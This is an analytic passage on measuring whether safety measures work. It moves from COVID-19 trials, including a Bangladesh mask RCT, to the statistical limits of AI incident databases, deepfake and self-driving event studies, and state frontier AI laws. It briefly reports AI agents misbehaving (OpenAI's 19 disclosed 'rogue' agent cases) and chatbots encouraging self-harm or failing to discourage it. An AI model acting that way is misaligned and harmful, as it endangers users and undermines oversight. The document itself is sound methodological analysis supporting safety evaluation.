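Results from one setting also may not hold in another. In *Reopening schools in a context of low COVID-19 contagion*, Godøy, Grøtting and Hart (2022) studied Norwegian schools that reopened after six weeks, with people who had little exposure to classrooms as the comparison group. They found no rise in infections among pupils, parents or teachers overall, though infections may have risen slightly and temporarily among upper secondary teachers. Norway had few infections at the time, whereas Sweden kept its lower secondary schools open while the virus was widespread there.

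### Why there were so few trials

In a randomised trial, researchers assign measures at random, so they don't have to argue that an accident amounted to random assignment. But they ran very few trials of non-drug measures during the pandemic. *Informed decisions about public health and social measures* reports that 3,571 trials of COVID-19 drugs had been registered by April 2022 but only 35 of non-drug measures, of which 17 had reported results. *Non-pharmaceutical interventions to reduce COVID-19 transmission in the UK*, a review of 151 British studies, found 100 modelling studies and two randomised trials.

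Urgency was one reason there were few randomised trials. Governments had to act before researchers could design complicated trials, and nobody had protocols ready, as the *Executive Summary to the Royal Society report* explains. Governments also introduced measures nationwide and in combination, because they expected them to complement one another. This left little room for trials, and it also makes the observational data hard to interpret. In addition, researchers cannot assign individuals at random to most measures other than masks, as *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 transmission* describes. A school closure, for example, applies to every pupil in the school.

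Randomly assigning whole schools or villages avoids the last problem. Urgency is also a weaker reason not to randomise when a government is lifting measures than when it is imposing them, and a lottery can decide who reopens first.

### Two trials of looser rules

As Norway lifted restrictions in May and June 2020, Norwegian researchers gave some people in Oslo access to gyms, with rules on hygiene and distancing, and kept others out. *Covid-19 transmission in fitness centers in Norway* reports no increase in infections among those with access, and the government reopened gyms on 15 June. More people in the group without access had antibodies, perhaps because they exercised elsewhere, but the researchers advise caution about that result.

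The trial showed that such a lottery is feasible during an epidemic, but it offers weak evidence that gyms are safe when the virus is common. If one person in 5,000 catches the virus during a trial with 2,000 people in each group, researchers would expect 0.4 cases per group. Even if gyms tripled the risk, they would expect only about one case among the gym users. When critics raised the low number of infections, Helsingen, Løberg and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to: Letter to the Editor*, agreed that it was low but said that trial planners cannot control how much disease there will be.

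A larger trial, by Young and others, ran in English secondary schools and colleges from April to June 2021. Pupils and staff who had contact with an infected person at school normally had to isolate at home. According to *Study‐design in pandemics*, the researchers randomly assigned 99 schools to keep this rule and 102 to offer daily testing instead, and 162 of the 201 took an active part. *Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses* describes the daily testing routine. Contacts without symptoms took a rapid test on arrival each morning and stayed at school if it was negative, but still isolated in the evenings and at weekends. Five negative tests over a week ended the restrictions.

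The trial was designed to show that daily testing would not raise transmission by as much as 50% compared with isolation. *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK* reports that both this trial and another randomised trial of daily testing met that standard. Transmission could still have risen by a smaller amount. The review rated the evidence as less certain because one modelling study had concluded that testing could not contain outbreaks. But the findings are compatible, since a policy can fail to contain outbreaks and still do about as well as isolation.

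The trial estimated the effect of replacing one measure with another while regular testing and other school rules continued. No school sent contacts back to class without tests, so the trial could not show how much isolation achieved.

### A package in 600 villages

In *Impact of community masking on COVID-19*, Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues (2022) deliberately tested a package of measures in Bangladesh. They grouped 600 villages into similar pairs and randomly chose one village from each pair for an eight-week campaign. Staff brought free masks to every home and handed out more at markets and mosques. Promoters stopped people who weren't wearing masks in public places and asked them to put one on. Imams and other local leaders set an example and spoke in favour of masks.

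In the campaign villages, 42% of people wore masks properly, compared with 13% in the others. Symptomatic infections confirmed by blood test were 9.5% less common in the campaign villages, with a 95% interval from 0.5% to 18.5%. Because a lottery decided which villages got the package, these differences estimate the effect of the whole campaign without the need to separate its parts.

The researchers randomised whole villages because masks also protect the people around the wearer, and comparing neighbours would have missed that effect. Spillovers between villages were less likely because the control villages were at least 2 km from the campaign villages, though some control-village residents may still have gone to campaign villages to get masks.

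The price is a loss of precision, because people in one village tend to catch the virus together. The usual formula says that the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)·ρ

where m is the number of people per village and ρ is how strongly their outcomes are correlated. The trial had about 570 adults per village. With a correlation of only 0.01, which is an invented figure, the factor would be 6.7, and the 342,183 adults in the trial would provide about as much information as 51,000 people assigned one by one. Comparing similar villages within pairs recovers some of the loss.

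The 9.5% also measures the effect of the whole campaign, not of masks alone. If the campaign worked only by getting people to wear masks, and the benefit rose in proportion to mask-wearing, going from no masks to universal masks would cut infections by about a third. *Instrumental variables for implementation science* uses the trial to illustrate this kind of reasoning, in which random assignment to the campaign serves to estimate the effect of masks. But the campaign also raised the share of people who kept their distance, from 24% to 29%. Abaluck and colleagues think masks were the main cause, partly because nobody in either group kept their distance in the crowded mosques. They acknowledge, though, that few women attend mosques and that women's infections fell by just as much.

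Chikina, Pegden and Recht (2022), in *Re-analysis on the statistical sampling biases of a mask promotion trial*, doubt that the mask campaign reduced infections at all. The campaign villages had 1,086 confirmed cases, only 20 fewer than the 1,106 in the other villages. The case rates differ because staff enrolled 170,497 people in the campaign villages and 156,938 in the others. The staff who sought consent knew which villages had the campaign, and they recorded households as absent 1.4 times as often in the others.

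The imbalance alone could hardly have produced the whole result. Even if none of the 13,559 additional people had been infected, the rate among the rest would still have been about 2% lower than in the control villages, so the additional people would have needed to be almost free of reported infections to account for most of the 9.5% difference. Chikina and colleagues accept that this may be unlikely. Their stronger point is that staff took blood only from people who reported symptoms, and the campaign could have changed what people reported. Abaluck answered earlier critics in *Jason Abaluck writes me about masks and the Bangladesh RCT study* (Abaluck, 2021) by pointing to a similar and more precise fall in symptoms, of between 7% and 17%. This makes chance less likely but does not rule out biased reporting, because symptoms are self-reported too.

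### Separate lotteries for the parts

Abaluck and colleagues also used separate lotteries to decide whether a campaign village got surgical or cloth masks, whether households received door signs, whether everyone got text reminders twice a week, and whether the village leader could earn a certificate or $190 for a public project. Because the lotteries were separate, a village with text reminders was about as likely as any other to have surgical masks. This design keeps collinearity close to zero and lets most of the campaign villages contribute to every comparison. Statisticians call this a factorial trial, and AI companies could test safeguards in the same way.

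Other lotteries took place between households. Observers in a market cannot tell where a passer-by lives, so the researchers used mask colour to distinguish the groups. In one village, blue masks might go to households that had promised aloud to wear them and green masks to the rest. The colours were reversed in another village so that a preference for blue would not be mistaken for an effect of the promise.

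None of the additions detectably changed how many people wore masks, although the health experts and policymakers the researchers had surveyed mostly expected text messages, promises and incentives to help. The trial could not show a difference between surgical and cloth masks. Infections were 11% lower with surgical masks (interval 22% lower to no change) and 6% lower with cloth ones (22% lower to 10% higher), and these intervals overlap heavily.

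The lotteries did not vary the core of the campaign, which was free masks, promoters and the support of local leaders. Every campaign village got all three, so the trial itself cannot separate their effects. Abaluck and colleagues instead compared two small pilot studies, one in July 2020 without promoters in public places and one in August with them. They estimate that the promoters accounted for 19 of the 29 percentage points by which the campaign raised mask-wearing.

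This before-and-after comparison assumes that nothing else changed the campaign's effect between the pilots and the main trial. The promoters may well have been essential, but the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence that text messages added little. To get equally strong evidence, the researchers would have had to withhold promoters from some campaign villages at random, and if promoters matter as much as the pilots suggest, fewer people there would have worn masks.

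## AI incident records and before-and-after studies

Researchers outside AI companies can rarely assign safety measures at random, as Abaluck and colleagues did with their mask campaign. Most have to work from incident records instead, and the simplest approach is to compare the number of incidents before and after a measure. This works only if the number of recorded incidents changes mainly because harm changes, and if there are enough incidents to distinguish a real fall from chance. Public records of AI incidents mostly meet neither condition.

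### What an incident count mixes together

An incident count is the product of the three factors that Abraham and colleagues distinguish:

recorded incidents = harm per use × amount of use × chance of being recorded

Most safety measures should reduce harm per use, but a change in either of the other factors can hide the effect. Suppose a government requires companies to report incidents, and on the same day requires stricter misuse filters. With invented figures, the result could look like this:

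| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 million | 120 million |
| Incidents per million conversations | 10 | 7 |
| True number of incidents | 1,000 | 840 |
| Share recorded | 5% | 15% |
| Recorded incidents | 50 | 126 |

The filters cut harm per conversation by 30%, and the true number of incidents falls by 16% even though use has grown. But the number of recorded incidents rises to 2.5 times its earlier level. Dividing by the number of conversations doesn't correct this, because the recorded rate also more than doubles, from 0.5 to 1.05 per million conversations. An analyst who overlooked the reporting rule would conclude that the filters had failed.

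Recording only a small share of incidents does little harm to a before-and-after comparison if that share stays the same, as with infections in an epidemic, but usually nobody knows whether it did. If a database holds 50 incidents from one year and 40 from the next, and it captured between 5% and 10% of incidents in each, the true change could range from a 60% fall to a 60% rise. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) describes the general version of this calculation, in which the range widens as the unreported share grows. Some industries come close to full reporting. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the American aviation authority. At that level, better reporting could raise the count by a tenth at most.

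*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that an AI incident must pass to reach a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it and make a record that survives. That record has to reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. If 70% of incidents passed each filter, 12% would reach the database. Raising the share at one filter to 90% would increase the number of recorded incidents by 29%, even if the amount of harm stayed the same.

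Mengesha and colleagues also tried to separate harm from exposure in conversations where American users sought support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. They estimate that these conversations increased from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose by about 70%, from 2.4 million to 4 million, but the share fell from 60% to 33%.

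That fall comes from failure rates that OpenAI published for its successive models, so it is not independent evidence that safeguards worked. Because nobody had counted harmful answers directly, Mengesha and colleagues multiplied the estimated number of conversations by those rates, and assumed that other companies' chatbots had the same rates. The estimate also can't show which of OpenAI's changes was responsible.

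### The main records in late 2026

The AI Incident Database collects reports of alleged harms and near harms involving AI, mostly from news articles that members of the public submit. It held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues examined it in the first half of 2026. In September its front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, showed incident number 1697. Only 123 named contributors sent in 84% of all submissions. Most of them pass on articles they happen to read, so the count could change if one of them set up a news alert.

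*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index for totals of 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and interprets the rise as a sign that deployment is outpacing safety work. But the same totals would appear if use grew by about 55% a year while harm per use and reporting stayed constant. Reporting has probably changed too. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposing biases in the incident database: public interest in AI leads to more reports, while incidents that have become routine get less coverage.

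The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a larger monitor that it presents as an evidence base for policymakers. Language models sort news stories into incidents and hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident). Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor. The software groups articles about one event only if they appear within four days of each other, so news of a lawsuit months after an accident can count as a second incident.

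The monitor had 8 entries on harmful chatbot conversations about self-harm for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles, one event remained for 2024 and three for 2025. In the AI Incident Database, by contrast, a single entry can cover a very large number of cases. Its 12 matching entries for 2025, which included an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases in total.

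The choice of database therefore matters a great deal. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) drew 1,143 of its 1,331 incidents involving children from the OECD monitor and only 47 from the AI Incident Database. Both databases rely on press reports, and *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that such databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. A comparison between a well-known company and an obscure one would partly reflect how much press coverage each receives.

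An analyst could count only severe incidents, which the press is less likely to miss, but this requires people to agree on what is severe. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently rated the same ten incidents, and their agreement on severity was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ten incidents is a small sample, but the result suggests that an analyst's judgement could substantially change a count of severe incidents.

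More specialised records have similar limits. *AI Hacking Incidents* lists 289 cyberattacks in which investigators reported or credibly suspected AI use: 5 in 2023, 27 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. According to the site, it counts published reports, which show what people noticed and wrote up. Only 57 of the attacks were reported by two or more independent publishers.

Laws now require some incident reports, but mostly of rare and extreme events. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the legal definitions. The EU's AI Act covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights, with deadlines of two to 15 days. California's SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that causes injury, and New York's RAISE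 Act uses the same definition. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the two state laws do not require public disclosure, and that EU reports go to different authorities with no mandate to combine or publish them. Outside researchers may therefore never see these data.

Companies know the most about their own AI incidents but have reasons to keep quiet about them. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, AI Incident Database founder McGregor (2026) blames legal liability, because a company's honest account of what went wrong could become evidence against it in court. Many companies instead keep user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without describing anything as harm.

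OpenAI has been unusually open about incidents, though selectively. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026. Three weeks earlier, *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) cited an Axios report of at least tens of thousands of incidents at OpenAI and other companies, most of them not known to have caused real-world harm. The two counts are based on very different thresholds, so they need not conflict. But if OpenAI alone had 20,000 such incidents, it would have selected about one in a thousand to publish. Most of the 19 cases also date from May or June, so a chart by publication date would show a false surge in the autumn.

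| Record | What it contains | Size | What could change the count besides harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harms and near harms, mostly from the news | 1,460 in early 2026 | Contributors' effort, media interest |
| OECD monitor | News stories that language models classify | 9,218 incidents, 5,312 hazards | Media interest, duplicate entries |
| EU, California and New York reports | Serious or critical incidents | Mostly not public | Legal definitions, compliance |
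| OpenAI's published cases | Misbehaviour by its agents | 19 by 16 October 2026 | Detection, willingness to publish |

### Media records and mandatory reports of self-driving cars

Self-driving cars allow a direct check on incident records based on media reports. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) calls them the one kind of AI whose exposure is largely known, because regulators can count miles as well as crashes. California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total miles every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these collision reports with self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025.

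The two monthly series had a correlation of 0.123, so one accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Allowing for reporting delays of up to six months raised the correlation to at most 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", separately for each source. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses this as the share of the possible improvement over chance:

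kappa = (15.3 − 9.7) / (100 − 9.7) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 would be perfect agreement. On this evidence, the media record is almost useless for judging whether a given month was good or bad on California's roads.

Media bias only partly explains the low correlation. The database had at most four incidents in any month and usually none, even counting those outside California. Suppose California had 11 collisions in an average month, with a standard deviation of 5, and the database picked up a random 7% of them. Even this unbiased sample would have a correlation of just under 0.4 with the full record, because such small counts vary so much by chance. The actual correlation is lower still, so press selection and the inclusion of incidents outside California probably matter too.

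Raw incident counts were flat, while incidents per million miles fell slightly between December 2020 and November 2024. The fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), and the rate divides incidents from several states by miles driven in California alone.

Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can learn more from the same database by reading the reports than by counting them. They left out Tesla, whose cars had human supervision, and identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its exit in 2023. This reasonably shows that the text of the reports contains useful information. But the experts who read them already knew the industry's history, and all three turning points are changes in how much companies drove rather than how safely they drove.

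### The Cruise suspension

Cruise suspended its operations in October 2023 after one of its robotaxis reportedly struck a pedestrian and dragged her 20 feet. In the mandatory record, its collisions fell from between six and eight a month to nearly zero. In the AI Incident Database, which draws on media reports, risk appeared to rise by 0.37 standard deviations over the following six months, because the accident and the suspension made news. A researcher using only that database could have concluded that the suspension increased risk.

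The drop in collisions is easy to attribute to the suspension. All the collisions were Cruise's, the law required the company to report them, and they fell abruptly and almost to zero. No other measure could plausibly have done this within weeks. But collisions fell because the cars stopped driving. With no miles driven, there is no collision rate to compare, so the suspension provides no evidence on whether any safeguard made a mile of driving safer. The number of collisions prevented also depends on how Cruise's passengers traveled instead, since some presumably rode with Waymo or human drivers, who also have collisions.

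### Thirty-nine events, tested one at a time

Abraham and colleagues then looked for effects of 17 events concerning self-driving cars and 22 concerning deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. For self-driving cars, they compared average risk in the six months before and after each event. For deepfakes, they compared the three months before and after. They measured deepfake risk as the difference between the number of incidents in a month and the number expected from the popularity of deepfake software on the code-sharing site GitHub, media attention and the general trend.

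The researchers used t-tests, which compare the difference between two averages with the scatter of the monthly values. If none of the 22 events had an effect, about one would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. They therefore adjusted the results to limit the expected share of false positives among the events that pass.

None of the 17 self-driving events showed a significant effect, and the estimates did not tend to go in the expected direction. Of the eight events that should have reduced risk, three were followed by a fall in incidents and four by a rise. These results are weak evidence about the events' effects, because 75 self-driving incidents in 128 months is an average of only three or four per six-month window, and only a very large effect could be detected with so few.

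The tests also include a case of perfect collinearity. A self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in March 2018, and Uber suspended testing almost immediately. With monthly data, the accident and the suspension have identical windows, so both get an estimate of −0.68. Anyone reading the accident's row on its own would wrongly conclude that the crash had reduced risk.

For deepfakes, a minority of the 22 events passed the test. Abraham and colleagues report these six in detail:

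| Event | Date | Change in risk (standard deviations) | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas law on election deepfakes | September 2019 | −0.54 | 0.305 |
| Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge | December 2019 | +1.77 | 0.006 |
| California's deepfake laws | January 2020 | +1.09 | 0.146 |
| TikTok's policy update | August 2020 | −1.78 | 0.002 |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | +0.44 | 0.288 |
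| EU AI Act enters into force | August 2024 | +0.29 | 0.068 |

Most of these estimates can't be interpreted separately because the periods they compare overlap. Facebook's challenge, a contest to build software that detects deepfakes, is dated 1 December 2019 in the data. California's laws took effect on 1 January 2020, and Facebook banned deepfakes on 6 January, 36 days after the challenge started. The three months after the challenge started therefore include much of the period in which the laws and the ban should have had an effect, and the three months before the laws include the challenge's first month. The estimate for the challenge attributes the rise in risk to the challenge, and it would also have included part of any reduction in deepfakes that the ban caused.

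This was typical, as 17 of the 22 events came less than three months from another event on the list. An American executive order and a G7 code of conduct appeared on the same day, 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley Declaration.

Abraham and colleagues also grouped the events into four waves and compared the six months before and after each wave, which in effect tests the events in a wave as a package. Risk rose significantly after the waves of early 2020 and early 2022 and did not change significantly after the other two. Grouping avoids the need to separate the effects of events that happened close together, but it doesn't show what would have happened without the wave. Abraham and colleagues think the two rises reflect an upward trend that had already begun.

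### Did TikTok's policy work?

The TikTok result does not establish that the intervention worked, though it is the most tempting of the 39 to read that way because it is large, significant and in the hoped-for direction. Abraham and colleagues write that this early intervention "did work", and conclude that platform-level measures can succeed where international declarations fail. But in the appendix that describes the tests, they say that the design captures associations in time, that other events may fall within the windows, and that readers should treat the results as descriptive.

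No other event on the list falls within six months of August 2020, which supports TikTok's policy as the cause, but the list is incomplete. When Abraham and colleagues used an algorithm to find the dates at which deepfake risk changed, it put the start of the low period in July 2020, the month before the policy. With so few incidents, a one-month difference proves little. However, they label the period "COVID-era suppression", which suggests an explanation unrelated to TikTok.

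The small number of incidents is a more serious weakness. From July 2020 to September 2021, the database recorded about 0.3 deepfake incidents a month, slightly more than the 0.2 a month in the three years before. Measured risk still fell because the model predicted more incidents than were recorded. A three-month window at this rate contains about one incident, and if incidents occur at random, there is a 41% chance that it contains none. The low p-value may even result from months without incidents, because three such months would give nearly identical values and a t-test gives a lower p-value when values vary less.

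The same test also gives an effect of +1.77 for Facebook's challenge, almost exactly the size of the −1.78 but in the opposite direction. Abraham and colleagues attribute this rise in risk to "heightened adversarial discovery". Risk was also unusually low before the challenge, so some rise was likely anyway. If explanations like these are enough to dismiss the +1.77, the −1.78 deserves no more trust.

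A better test would compare TikTok with other platforms, because TikTok's policy applied only to TikTok. If the policy worked, deepfakes should have become rarer there relative to other platforms. The total across all platforms is a poor measure of the policy's effect, particularly when it is about one incident per quarter.

### How many incidents a study needs

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size. For two counts over equal exposure, before and after a measure, the variance of the log of their ratio is approximately

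1/n₁ + 1/n₂

where n₁ and n₂ are the expected numbers of incidents in the two periods. For 80% power at the usual 5% threshold, the true effect must be 2.8 times the standard error.

A 30% cut is an effect of −0.36 on the log scale, so the standard error can be at most 0.127 and the variance at most 0.0162. Since n₂ is 0.7 times n₁, this requires about 150 incidents before the measure and 105 after it. Other effects need the following numbers:

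| True cut in incidents | Needed before | Needed after |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,490 | 1,340 |
| 20% | 355 | 284 |
| 30% | 150 | 105 |
| 50% | 49 | 25 |

These figures assume that incidents occur independently and that there is no trend, no change in reporting and no other measure. Real counts usually vary more than chance alone would produce. In the deepfake data, Abraham and colleagues found a variance 1.85 times as large as chance would produce, even after accounting for exposure, media attention and time. At that level, detecting a 30% cut would require about 280 incidents before and 190 after. If overlap with other measures also raised the variance tenfold, the numbers would be about 2,800 and 1,900.

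Most AI records cannot meet even the basic requirement. At the average rate of self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, collecting 150 would take 21 years. OpenAI's 19 cases could support only a very crude comparison. Even if they were all the cases from some period, the number in the next period of the same length would have to fall to seven or fewer, a drop of at least 63%, before chance became an unlikely explanation.

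Deepfake incidents come closer to supporting a before-and-after study. The database recorded about 6.5 a month from March 2022 to September 2025, so a study would need 23 months of data on each side of a measure. But a longer window includes more of the other measures. Fourteen of the 22 events on the deepfake list took place within 19 months, between January 2023 and August 2024. No window length provides enough incidents without also including too many measures.

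### A controlled study of a law and a shutdown

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) is the best-controlled study of an AI safety policy from 2025 and 2026. Instead of using incident databases, it counts posts on three websites where people share fake sexual images of real people. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes publishing such images a federal crime and requires platforms to remove them on request. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for this material, shut down after losing a service provider. Because the two events were so close together, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated them as one package from the start.

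For each website, they built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of forums for other kinds of pornography on the same site. They chose the weights so that the mix tracked the deepfake forum's activity before the package, then used it to estimate what that activity would have been over the next 23 weeks without the package. This is better than a plain before-and-after comparison because it removes the effects of events that affect the whole site, such as an outage or a holiday.

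The researchers tested whether a gap could be due to chance by repeating the analysis with each of the other forums as the target. On the site they call A, the deepfake forum had 737 more posts a week than its control, and the gap was the most extreme of the 27 tests. Site B had 103 more AI-generated posts a week, with no significant change in two related categories. Requests on 4chan rose by about 3,300 posts a week, but only ten forums were available for that test, so the p-value could not be lower than 0.1.

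Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the package moved activity to other sites instead of reducing it. The evidence against a large decline on these three sites is good, but the evidence that the package caused the increase is weaker. According to their figures, MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts in its seven years, or about 134 a week. Even if it had become much busier by the end, its former users probably could not account for 737 extra posts a week on site A alone. Better image generators could have caused the rise in AI content, and using ordinary pornography as the control group would not rule that out.

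The timing on site A also raises doubts, because activity there began to diverge from the control in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote. A British deadline for websites to assess the risk of illegal content fell on 16 March. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro reran the analysis from that date and found similar gaps, but acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of the American law, the British law and the shutdown.

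The most useful lesson from before-and-after studies is to also track harm outside the places a safety measure covers. The model-sharing site Civitai banned deepfakes of real people in 2025, and *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) cites an investigation that found about 5,000 deepfake models had since moved to another site, Hugging Face. Counting models only on Civitai would have made the ban look like a complete success.

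### Sampling conversations instead of collecting incidents

Researchers can avoid several of these problems by sampling what an AI system does instead of waiting for reports. For *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) collected 2 million public conversations with Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, between 19 February and 27 March 2026. Grok made an image in about 50,000 of them, and in roughly 3% of those it produced a sexualised image of a real person without consent. This rate has a known denominator, and media attention does not affect which conversations enter the sample.

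It can't show whether X's earlier restrictions on image generation worked, because sampling began after they were in place. The best-known earlier figure is the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate that Grok made millions of sexualised images in the weeks after its image-editing feature appeared, which is a total rather than a rate.

For the next change in Grok's safeguards, however, this method could provide enough data within days. Fontana and colleagues found about 40 harmful conversations a day, so four days before the change and four days after would supply the 150 and 105 cases needed to detect a 30% cut. Other measures would be much less likely to take effect in such a short window, but the method still couldn't separate the effects of safeguards that arrived in the same software update.

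Sampling, like reporting, can make a change in measurement look like a change in harm. The language model that screened the images flagged 2,643 conversations, but only about 1,500 remained in the final count after human checks, so using a different screening model in the second period could shift the measured rate. Another 1,436 conversations, nearly as many as the final count, dropped out because their images could no longer be retrieved. X or the users may have deleted them. If X began deleting harmful images faster, the measured rate would fall even if Grok made just as many, unless researchers saved each image as soon as it appeared.

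## Comparing AI laws across places and start dates

When a law applies in one place but not another, the place without it can serve as a comparison group, which most before-and-after studies lack. If incidents fall in the state with the law but not in its neighbour, neither the news nor the general progress of AI can easily explain the difference. For frontier AI, however, places with and without a law mostly use the same products from the same companies.

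### Laws that start at different dates

Difference-in-differences relies on parallel trends and is simplest when some states adopt a law on the same day and the others never do. But states usually adopt laws at different times. In an invented example, a law cuts incidents by 10% in its first year and 30% in its second.

| State | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early (law from January 2024) | 100 | 90 | 70 |
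| Late (law from January 2025) | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Never | 100 | 100 | 100 |

According to Stone and colleagues, Goodman-Bacon showed in 2021 that the usual regression with place and date terms is a weighted average of all the two-group comparisons in such data. One of these uses the early state as the control for the late one between 2024 and 2025. Incidents fall by 10% in the late state and 22% in the early one, so the law appears to raise incidents by 16%. The early state is a poor control because its incidents are still falling as the law's effect grows. Comparing the early state with the late one in 2024 is fine, since the late state has no law yet.

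With all three states included, the regression estimates that the law cuts incidents by 10%, although the average cut over the three state-years with the law is 17%. Without the state that never adopts the law, the regression estimates a 2% rise, even though the law reduces incidents wherever it is in force.

Callaway and Sant'Anna's method avoids this error. It groups states by adoption date, compares each group only with states that do not yet have the law, then averages the results. In the example, it recovers the 10% and 30% for the early state and the 10% for the late one. Without the third state, the method gives an estimate only for 2024, because every state has the law in 2025. Another method, by Borusyak and others, fits the regression only to places and dates without the law, then uses it to predict what would have happened in the other places and dates if there had been no law.

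Like the usual regression, neither method can separate two laws that every state adopts together.

When only one state adopts a law, researchers often use synthetic control, the method Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro applied to deepfake forums. Here the control would be a weighted mix of other states, perhaps 60% Ohio and 40% Georgia. The mix can account for influences that change over time, which a fixed term for each place misses, if the states responded to those influences similarly before the law. But the method assumes that the law doesn't affect the other states, and it needs enough states without the law, because with only four the lowest possible p-value is 0.2.

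Better estimators leave other problems unsolved. In *Using Difference-in-Differences to Identify Causal Effects of COVID-19 Policies* (2020), Goodman-Bacon and Marcus warned that governments adopted pandemic measures in packages and in response to rising infections, that people took precautions before they were ordered to, and that measures in one place affected its neighbours. All these problems have counterparts in AI.

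### What the frontier laws require, and from when

Laws in three American states and the EU require frontier AI developers to report serious incidents. The table covers the duties of large developers. A dash means the EU's reporting rule contains no such duty.

| Law | Incident reports from | Usual deadline | Published safety framework | Independent audit | Public incident totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
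| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days | From 1 January 2026 | None | Yearly from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | From 1 January 2028 | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly, first by 1 January 2029 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | "Without undue delay" | – | – | – |
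| **Same or different?** | New York and Illinois coincide | New York and Illinois coincide | Same duty in all three states, different dates | Illinois only | Same duty in all three states, different dates |

The three state laws are nearly identical. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define a critical safety incident in the same four parts and set the same 24-hour reporting deadline when lives are in immediate danger. All three apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place the heavier duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

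New York's law originally differed more from California's. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, legislators replaced the law's definition of a large developer with California's and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. These changes simplify compliance, but they also remove differences that researchers could have used to study the laws' effects.

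An analyst has to take start dates from the laws themselves, because summaries can be misread. The Illinois frontier AI act takes effect on 1 January 2027, except for the framework and audit requirements, which start in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) can be read as saying that incident reporting also starts in 2028. A study that used that date would wrongly treat 2027 as a year without the reporting duty.

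The EU is even harder to code because no single date can represent the whole AI Act in a regression. Besides the rule for the most capable models, the Act has a reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that a 2026 amendment postponed the main rules for these systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 if the AI is part of a product that already has its own safety rules. But Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the postponement as covering sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. The reporting duty is in Article 73, in another chapter, so it may not have been postponed.

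### Why these dates identify so little

California had the only state law of this kind in force during 2026. New York and Illinois follow a year later, and more than forty states have none. A researcher might use these differences to compare incidents in California with incidents in Texas.

Comparing states is hard because the laws regulate companies, and the same few companies serve every state. New York's law covers any frontier model that is "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" there, which includes a Californian company's model once New Yorkers use it. A safety framework or an audit applies to the whole company. A company could in principle run a misuse filter only in New York, but it has little reason to maintain a weaker one for Texas.

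Suppose SB 53 led companies to improve their filters, and incidents per million conversations fell from 100 to 80 in every state. Comparing California with Texas would show no effect. If only half of the improvement reached Texas, the rate there would fall to 90, and the law would appear to cut incidents by 11% instead of 20%. So a null result from such a comparison would not show that the law failed.

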